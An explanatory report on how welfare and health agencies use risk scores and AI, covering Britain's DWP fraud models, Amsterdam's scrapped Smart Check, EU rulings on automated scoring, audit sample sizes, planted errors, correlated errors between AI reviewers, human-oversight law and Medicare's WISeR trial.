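In Britain, the Public Law Project (2024), a legal charity, had to use public reports, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests to piece together how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores claims.

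Being selected for review can be hard to contest even when the person knows it has happened. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose Universal Credit claim DWP repeatedly reviewed from August 2024, although her doctor warned that the reviews were harming her. One review left her with nearly £2,000 to repay. An independent examiner twice upheld her complaints, once because DWP had given her wrong advice and once because it had ignored her requests for support. Neither finding addressed why DWP kept selecting her, and it's not known whether software played any part.

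### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model without these faults. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, its Smart Check used 15 pieces of data to label new welfare applications as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city tested the model for bias, found some, and revised it.

Amsterdam then tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, so the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Officials had found that it was still not "fair and effective", in the words of a second account on the fund's site. The city later gave journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

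A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could not have discovered the bias from her own file, because it showed only when someone compared many applicants. Challenges to a model therefore usually have to come from auditors, journalists or groups of claimants, while an individual can more easily correct her own data.

### How Britain scores requests for advances

New Universal Credit claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP uses a model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent and refers the riskiest to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes the safeguards. Staff don't see the scores, and they aren't told that the model made the referral. They also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, which should reduce automation bias and lets the department find some of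 the fraud that the model misses.

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports similar safeguards in an algorithm that the campaign group investigated with disabled people in Manchester. The group concluded that the algorithm did not decide the outcome of reviews, but establishing this took three years.

Being flagged is also a small burden for most honest applicants. If staff approved a flagged request, the typical delay was one day. Before DWP had the model and its other data-driven checks, it made all claimants attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before paying an advance, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record.

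The model's accuracy is unclear. DWP says it is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample. If 3% of that sample were fraudulent, about 9% of the model's flags would be right, and if 30% were, about 87% would be. DWP publishes neither the sample's fraud rate nor the share of flags that are right. Schofield (2025), DWP's top official, wrote to members of parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million.

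DWP also counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the request. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a flagged request, the model's measured accuracy goes up. According to the transparency record, the model learns from past outcomes, so it could learn to repeat such mistakes.

The fairness assessment shows the COMPAS problem in welfare decisions. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have their requests flagged, but staff refused about the same share of flagged requests in both groups. So the flags were about equally reliable, but non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to get a flag that staff then dismissed. The model did worse on both measures for applicants aged 55 to 65. They were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, and their flags were 0.58 times as likely to be right. DWP said it would retrain the model.

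The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined the model and took no further action in August 2026. Classified information from DWP convinced the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). But a model can produce different results for different nationalities without using nationality, because other details about a claim may be related to it. An applicant who wants to contest the IMA's conclusion can't see the evidence behind it. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project argues that people need to know when an automated tool has played a part in a decision about them.

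Someone whose advance is refused can appeal and argue that her request was honest. But according to the transparency record, there is "no distinct process for the model", so she has no separate way to argue that it should not have picked her out.

### The test disclosed in November 2026

DWP is now testing a model that would help choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. IBTimes UK reports that researchers fear it could disadvantage some claimants. In October 2026, a month before that report, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In its reply, published by UK Parliament, DWP gave no rates and denied that AI refers claims directly for fraud investigation. That denial is compatible with the test, since these reviews look for honest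 mistakes as well as fraud.

The reviews affect far more people than a typical fraud investigation. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through a review in the coming years. In 2024–25, only 20% of reviewed claims turned out to be incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP had assumed about 30%, according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. A more accurate model could spare many people with correct claims from being reviewed.

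To show that the new model does this, DWP would have to compare the claims the model selects with a random sample. The department already checks samples of claims each year to estimate fraud and error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the resulting overpayment rate for Universal Credit as 8.5% in 2025–26. That is a share of the money paid, not of claims, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20%.

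### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighed her data. Without the ruling, the agency could say that only the lender had made a decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had reached the score.

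This rule partly offsets the effect of accuracy. Lenders have more reason to rely heavily on a score that is usually right, but heavier reliance makes the law more likely to treat the score as a decision.

In February 2025 the same court considered what explanation the person is owed. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

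An explanation of this kind helps a customer find wrong data. If she learns that one bill recorded as unpaid made the difference, she can prove that she paid it. The explanation is less help if she wants to challenge the model, because knowing that an unpaid bill lowered her score doesn't tell her whether people with unpaid bills default more often.

The SCHUFA ruling may also offer little to someone whom a welfare model only selects for a check. The score is the reason the caseworker opens her file, but if he never sees it, he can hardly draw strongly on it when he decides her claim. Neither ruling binds British courts.

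### Choosing people without a score

If risk scores were abolished, officials would still choose whom to investigate or jail, but they would go back to tips, habit and their own impressions. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners can gravitate toward familiar patterns as well as rely too much on risk scores.

Some risk scores are better than unaided judgment. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges are supposed to jail defendants who might not return to court. They calculated that ranking defendants by an algorithm's risk score could cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates or crime. This was a simulation, and nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who had released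 defendants similar to those the strict judges jailed.

The case for COMPAS is weaker. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, and so did a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. When a simple formula predicts as well as a secret one, a court can require the one that a defendant can check without losing accuracy.

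Risk scores can also be easier to examine than officials' decisions. Journalists could rebuild Rotterdam's model and vary one detail at a time to see how the score changed. They couldn't have tested a caseworker's hunch this way, and the caseworker might not have known why he picked someone. But this advantage depends on the city releasing its model, and most of what DWP has published about its own model leaves out the information needed for such a test.

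### What a fair challenge could look like

Asking a person to prove a well-calibrated score wrong makes little sense. They can more reasonably try to show that it leaves out something important about them. Suppose a man scored at a 70% risk of burglary has since had an injury, unknown to the model, that makes burglary very difficult. If such injuries are ten times as common among people who don't reoffend, his risk falls from 70% to about 19%. If his score had been 90%, the same injury would lower his risk only to about 47%.

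Officials have to be free to act on facts that the model didn't use, but this is risky because reviewers often overrule good systems when they shouldn't. One compromise would be to let officials depart from the score because of those facts, but not because they would have weighed the model's inputs differently.

People should be able to challenge the model without proving their own innocence. A 60-year-old whose request for an advance is flagged could point out that flags for people her age are much less reliable, whether or not her own flag was right. To do that, she needs the agency to publish how often its flags are right for different groups.

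She can also accept the score and dispute what the agency does with it. Let B be the benefit of acting against someone who really has done wrong, and H the harm of acting against someone who hasn't. Acting does more good than harm on average only if the person's risk is above

H / (H + B)

If asking an honest claimant for documents does a quarter as much harm as catching an incorrect claim does good, the request is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%. If wrongly stopping her payments does nine times as much harm as rightly stopping someone else's does good, stopping them is worthwhile only when the risk is above 90%. People will disagree about how large these harms and benefits are, and some would reject punishing anyone for a probability, however high. A claimant can make these arguments even against a perfectly calibrated score. If an agency stops her rent money at a score of 70%, she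 can object that 70% is too low for such a serious step, even if she can't find a mistake in her file.

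## Finding errors that nobody reports

Many people never dispute a wrong decision, because they don't notice the error or they assume the computer is right. An agency that wants to find those errors has to look for them itself, and the best way to look depends on how common the errors are.

Suppose a caseworker needs 12 minutes to check a decision properly. If one decision in ten is wrong, he comes across an error every two hours and soon learns what errors look like. If one in a thousand is wrong, he has to check for 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to reach each one. He is also likely to miss it, because people searching for something overlook it more often when it is rare.

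A random audit takes much less time than checking every decision, because the number of decisions it needs to sample depends on the error rate the agency wants to measure, and hardly at all on how many decisions the agency makes. Checking a million decisions for 12 minutes each takes 200,000 hours, while auditors could spend an hour on each of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions in 3,000 hours.

The audit would correct few errors by itself. If 1,000 of the million decisions were wrong, the 3,000 audited cases would include about three of those errors. Its main use is to show how often the system is wrong and in what way. If one of the three errors came from someone else's payslips, the agency could search its other files for the same fault.

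### How many cases to audit

If a system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)^k. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, an agency needs enough clean cases to push that chance down to 5%:

k = ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The agency needs a larger sample if it finds any errors.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if no errors turn up | If one error turns up | If two turn up |
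|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

Lijo applies this to the decision to stop checking. In the example where checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, an office would need to check 352 cases without finding an error before it could be confident that the system's error rate was below that level.

A system needs an error rate far below the limit to pass reliably. If its true error rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through the smallest sample without an error. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. An agency should therefore fix the sample size in advance, because a bad system would eventually pass if the agency kept drawing new samples until one had no errors.

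The result also applies only to the version of the system the auditors tested and the kinds of cases it was handling. An office that makes 20,000 decisions a year could not collect the largest sample in the table before the software changed.

### Auditors who don't see the answer

Auditors should decide each case from the evidence before anyone tells them what the system decided. Otherwise they may defer to the system, as the Greek teachers did when they thought a harsh mark came from an AI. Lijo likewise wants blind audits in studies of how much time AI saves, so that auditors apply the same standard to work done with and without AI.

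Comparing the auditor's answer with the system's output shows how often the system is wrong, and comparing it with the final decision shows how many of those errors the agency's reviewers had already corrected.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they get 2% of cases wrong and the system gets 0.1% wrong, they will disagree with it about 63 times in 3,000 cases, and the system will be right in about 60 of those. Someone else has to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer came from the computer. Auditors may also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in 3,000 cases shows that the error rate is below about 0.125%, not 0.1%. An auditor who works only from the claimant's file will be misled by a stranger's payslips in it, just as the system was, so some audits should include a call to the employer.

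### Which cases to choose

A simple random sample contains few people from small groups. Suppose again that 1% of claimants have unusual circumstances and the system gets 5% of their decisions wrong, compared with 0.05% of everyone else's. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these claimants and only one or two of their errors. If the agency audited 300 of them separately, it would expect to find 15 errors. It could still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of all claimants.

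The agency would need to check 300 cases from each group to rule out an error rate of 1%, so ten groups would require 3,000. It also has to know which groups to check. Complaints and errors found in the general sample can suggest some.

Audits should also check a larger share of the decisions that can do the most harm. Someone can lose her home if a payment is wrongly stopped, but usually not if she is overpaid by a few dollars. Financial auditors do something similar when they give every dollar, rather than every invoice, an equal chance of selection, which makes larger invoices more likely to be checked.

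But some harmful errors, such as missed underpayments, leave no flag to audit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* suggests what an agency loses by reviewing only flagged cases. In its simulation, when the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing its flags alone, and 25 met it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. When the AI flagged every detectable error, those numbers rose to 21 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews helped more than perfecting the AI, though this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how well both would work.

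### Planted errors

Where people still review decisions before they take effect, an agency can add files with known errors to the reviewers' queues. Airports do this with baggage screening, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then shows the screener whether he caught them. If a system were wrong once in a thousand cases, a caseworker who reads 50 files a day would see a real error about once a month. Adding one planted error for every 50 files would let him see one every day and increase his work by about 2%.

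The best evidence that planting errors improves detection comes from simpler tasks, such as searching for letters or cancerous cells. Planted errors can also be used to measure how well reviewers perform. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

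The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, only slightly more often than when the AI was correct (17%). An agency should therefore count how many planted errors reviewers actually correct.

That count also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers correct 44% of planted errors and 22 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which about 28 remain. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers. The errors in the first set were so obvious that the AI models found nearly all of them. Making the errors harder to find required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. To plant a similar error, a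 benefits office could remove a document that should have changed the decision.

### Deciding first and hiding doubtful predictions

A reviewer can also record his own decision before he sees the system's. This should help him notice errors, though he may also overturn more correct decisions. The case for it rests more on people's general tendency to agree with an answer they have already seen than on trials in offices like these. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. An office could limit these drawbacks by asking for an independent decision only in a random tenth of cases, or only before it stops someone's payments.

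Another approach is to show people a prediction only when it is likely to help. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They decided whether to treat each of these conditions, first without AI and then with it.

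The researchers showed one group all the AI's predictions. For the other group, they replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". They used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and hid a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. The table shows the results for the hidden predictions and the equivalent decisions in the other conditions.

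| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong AI predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The pattern for diagnoses was similar. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only two among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

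Real software would be worse at choosing what to hide because it wouldn't have the right answers. It would also display any error it made with high confidence. For example, a fraud detector would probably have very high confidence in a finding of fraud based on a stranger's wages in a claimant's file.

### Using a second AI

A second AI could check every decision without lapses in attention, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 AI models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had been guessing. Among 349 models answering harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

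Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. They also found that an AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. An agency that used an AI auditor to measure its error rate could underestimate that rate for the same reason.

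Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The most capable models made the most similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

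In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged both findings. Two unrelated models may both fail on a question because it is hard. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent sharing of errors disappeared, and some of it reversed. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models have the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers analyzed them alone, but more alike when they added other companies' models to the comparison.

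A later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), partly avoids this problem by using weaker models to judge difficulty. In it, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Together, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. In a wider comparison that included three Google models, adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation on one set of questions and lowered it slightly on another.

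Strong models clearly share many errors. They probably share more as they improve, though how much more depends on how researchers account for the difficulty of the cases. If a second AI checks a wrong decision and misses the error, it makes no difference to the person affected whether the two models had similar training or the case was just hard.

If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would catch about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. A weaker model might catch more. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the strongest models' errors and those of small open models, which were right about two-thirds of the time. At that accuracy, a small model would catch somewhat more than half of a strong model's errors, but it would also dispute about a third of the strong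 model's correct answers.

Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent judges and did worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made some of the same errors.

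In the test with planted errors in papers, however, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different models were "surprisingly uncorrelated" in which errors they caught. This may be because they were searching long documents, where each could notice something different, instead of answering the same short question. If so, an agency would do better to ask a second AI to look for contradictions in the file than to ask it to decide the claim again. The agency could also give the second AI different records, such as the employer's.

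Even an imperfect second AI can help staff choose what to check. Suppose a system gets 1,000 of a million decisions wrong, and a second AI disputes 40% of those and 1% of the correct ones. Staff would check about 10,400 disputed decisions, including 400 errors. The same number of randomly chosen decisions would include about ten errors. But staff who checked only disputed decisions would miss the other 600 errors, so the agency would still need random audits by people.

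### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on people to catch the errors of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on a system's output, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act therefore does not mention the tendency to miss rare errors, which would remain even if reviewers did not trust the system too much.

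The duty does not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These include systems used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that most research shows people can't do this reliably, and argues that the rules can do harm by giving agencies "a false sense of security" about flawed algorithms and letting them blame frontline staff for the results. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

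Reviewers still catch some errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught nearly half of the planted errors, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less than half as often when staff were involved. A rule requiring human review may therefore prevent some harm, but an agency that counts every reviewed decision as safe will greatly overestimate how much.

Green was mainly concerned with algorithms that make many errors. When a system is very accurate, there is less bad software that rules requiring human review can be used to excuse, but reviewers are even less likely to catch the remaining errors. Requiring approval before use would not be enough either. If the system were wrong once in a thousand cases, a trial of 300 would probably contain no errors.

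People who know about automation bias may still not check for errors, just as Lijo's AI reviewer often did not check even when warned. A better legal test would measure how many errors the overseers catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes between correcting single outputs and monitoring a system's results over time, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harms they have no power to prevent. If regulators read Article 14 this way, random audits and planted errors could provide the evidence that oversight works.

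### Keeping reviewers skilled

Reviewers and auditors also need to be able to decide a case without the system. Mitchell and colleagues connect this need to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, the people who must step in when it fails get less practice. Staff who join after the system arrives may never learn to do the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognize fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills. They support their diagnosis of the problem with research from several fields, but their paper does not test these remedies. Ordinary work alone may not preserve skills, because in *The Institutional Window*'s model, staff using a very accurate system had to handle nearly every case themselves to stay skilled.

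Caseworkers could practice more cheaply by doing blind audits, which require them to decide each case from the beginning. If 60 caseworkers shared 3,000 audits a year, each would do about one a week. They would need feedback on their answers, and an experienced colleague would have to settle disagreements. Planted errors would also let them practice recognizing failures that are now too rare to learn from.

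### A schedule for three error rates

The schedule below is for an agency that makes a million decisions a year. Its audit counts are a reasonable starting point, and the agency should add about 300 cases for each group it has reason to worry about.

| | 10% of decisions wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before decisions take effect | Every decision | Decisions that stop or reclaim money, and those a second AI disputes | Decisions that would be very hard to undo, and those a second AI disputes |
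| Random blind audits per year | 1,000, to find about 100 errors | 3,000, to find about 30 errors | 10,000, to find about 10 errors |
| Planted errors | A few, to measure how many reviewers catch | About one in 50 reviewed files | About one in 50 reviewed files, with more varied errors |
| Staff practice | Regular feedback on real errors | Rotation between reviewing and auditing | Weekly cases decided without the system, and training on past errors |

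If the error rate is 10%, the agency should also fix the most common faults or stop using the system, since even good reviewers would let thousands of errors through. If the rate is 0.1%, auditors who spent an hour on each of 10,000 cases a year would need a twentieth of the time it would take to check every decision for 12 minutes. They could expect to find about ten errors, which is enough to show that the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%, but too few to estimate reliably how many errors reviewers correct.

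A new system should start in the first column, whatever accuracy its supplier advertises, and move to the next only when audits of real decisions justify it. After a major update or a change in who applies, the agency should return to wider checks until it has audited enough new cases. Smaller agencies that use the same version of the software for similar decisions could pool their audits.

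## Appeals that still work when errors are rare

Random audits measure how often a system makes errors, but they miss most of the people harmed by those errors. A claimant can tell an agency that the payslips in her file belong to somebody else, which an auditor reading the same file can't see.

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that spending money on appeal courts can make more sense than spending it on better trials, because people who lose at trial have some idea whether the court made a mistake. If those with good grounds appeal and the others don't, the higher court hears only cases that probably contain an error, whereas improving trials would add to the cost of every case.

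That comparison changes when a computer makes the first decision, because an agency can pay once for an improvement that applies to a million cases. But a better program still relies on the records it receives. If the file contains payslips from someone else with the same name, letting the claimant point this out may be the quickest way to discover the mistake.

### When the theory holds

Shavell's argument depends on wronged people appealing more often than others. To appeal, wronged people have to learn of the decision, suspect that it is wrong and be able to afford an appeal. The appeal body also has to be good enough at spotting weak cases that people without grounds rarely appeal. Many Michigan workers could not appeal in time because the fraud notices went to online accounts they no longer checked.

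Schwartz (1995) argues in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* that this sorting would not last. If only wronged people appealed, a judge who knew that could reverse every decision without reading the file, and everyone would then have a reason to appeal. Shavell had suggested that procedural rules should forbid judges from drawing conclusions from the fact that someone appealed, but Schwartz objects that a rational judge would have no reason to obey. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell says he does not find the criticism problematic.

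An official hearing appeals against a very accurate system is instead tempted to reject them all because so few are justified. Shavell's rule would also help with this, because it requires the official to decide from the evidence in the case.

Some appeals still cost more than they are worth. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, gives an example in which a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary look shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. With these figures, neither step is worth its cost if the initial chance of reversal is below about 23%. Between 23% and about 69%, the court should take the preliminary look first, and above 69% it should go straight to a full appeal.

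If a system is wrong 1% of the time, perhaps 9% of complaints are justified, as in the earlier example, so at Shavell's prices nobody would get a hearing. But a benefits office can check a payslip for far less than $20,000. If a check costs $20 and correcting a wrong decision is worth $5,000, the check pays for itself if it has at least a 0.4% chance of leading to a correction. Cheap appeals matter more as a system improves, because a smaller share of complaints is then likely to be justified.

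Shavell would let appellants choose between the preliminary look and the full appeal, since they know the most about their own chances. A claimant with tax records that settle the matter could ask for the full appeal, while someone who only finds the amount odd could ask for the preliminary look.

### What reversal rates can't show

Medicare, the American health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, offers coverage through private insurers under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require doctors to get approval in advance for many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied all or part of 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials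 that were appealed.

Insurers reversed four in five appealed denials, but the reversals covered only about 9% of all denials. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. It would be 9% if everyone with a wrong denial appealed, and 98% if every denial that wasn't appealed was also wrong. KFF adds that some requests may have lacked required documents at first, so an insurer could have been right both to deny them and to approve them later.

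The US health department's inspector general got a better estimate of how many denials were wrong by randomly sampling 250 that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten, so appeals overturned roughly 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a wrong denial, appeals fixed only about half of the wrong ones.

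Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's later figures for patients who need further care after a hospital stay. The table's last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Requests denied, then approved on appeal |
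|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 7% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 8% |

Nursing facilities have by far the highest reversal rate. But appeals overturned about four times as many denials per 100 requests for long-term care hospitals as for nursing facilities.

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the inspector general treats the 95% figure as a sign that insurers had denied some patients necessary care, and worries about those who never appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. KFF suggests another reason for such high rates. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts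 the insurer's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may do better by giving in to the people who do appeal.

### Medicare's trial of AI

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom requires advance approval. In January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR in six states, where private companies use AI to help assess requests for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including a spinal injection for back pain. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, told KFF Health News that he made two trips to the clinic, ten hours of driving in all, to get an injection that used to take one trip (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 2026).

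The companies in Medicare's WISeR model earn a share of the money their denials save. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes several safeguards: a licensed clinician must review every denial, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, a company loses its payment for any denial overturned on appeal, and CMS audits decisions.

In Texas, physicians seem to have approved more than half of the requests that were not approved at first. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a newspaper report that about 62% of requests there were approved initially, rising to 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest.

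A formal appeal is harder to get, because a company's refusal of a request doesn't itself open Medicare's appeals process. According to an official decision reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the appeal comes after Medicare has denied the claim for payment. A doctor who wants to appeal therefore has to provide the treatment first, without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

Some people could not respond because they had received no decision. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in February CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey waiting for a decision letter. In Arizona, the company had sent no letters to doctors or patients. In Washington state, doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said they had since fixed most of the problems.

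One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. In Ohio, the company told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything for the time being. Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. In June 2026, lawmakers complained in a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026) that CMS had still not released comprehensive data. Without it, we can't yet tell from the trial whether better AI makes a denial harder to overturn.

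The payment rules do illustrate another benefit of appeals. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal improves first decisions because the people making them want to avoid reversal. The threat is weak if few people appeal. If one wrong denial in ten is reversed on appeal, and the company loses its payment only for that one, it keeps nine-tenths of what it would earn from wrong denials. To cancel that gain, CMS would also have to charge the company nine times the payment for each reversal. CMS also cuts payments to companies with low scores for accuracy and speed, but EFF found that the cut is only 5% to 10%.

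### When appeals create more errors than they fix

Appeal bodies also make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more as the original decisions become more accurate. Suppose an appeal body corrects 90% of the wrong decisions that reach it and reverses 2% of the correct ones. The table is based on a million decisions, where 30% of the people who were wronged and 3% of the others appeal.

| Error rate | Appeals | Errors fixed | New errors created | Share of reversals that are right |
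|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43,500 | 13,500 | 570 | 96% |
| 1% | 32,700 | 2,700 | 594 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 30,270 | 270 | 599 | 31% |

The appeal body is equally skilled in each row, but in the last one it creates more than twice as many errors as it fixes. If all errors count equally, it starts doing more harm than good once the system's error rate drops below about 0.22%. To break even at an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to reduce its mistaken reversals from 2% to 0.9%. To match the top row's ratio of new errors to fixed ones, it would have to mistakenly reverse no more than about one correct decision in 2,600.

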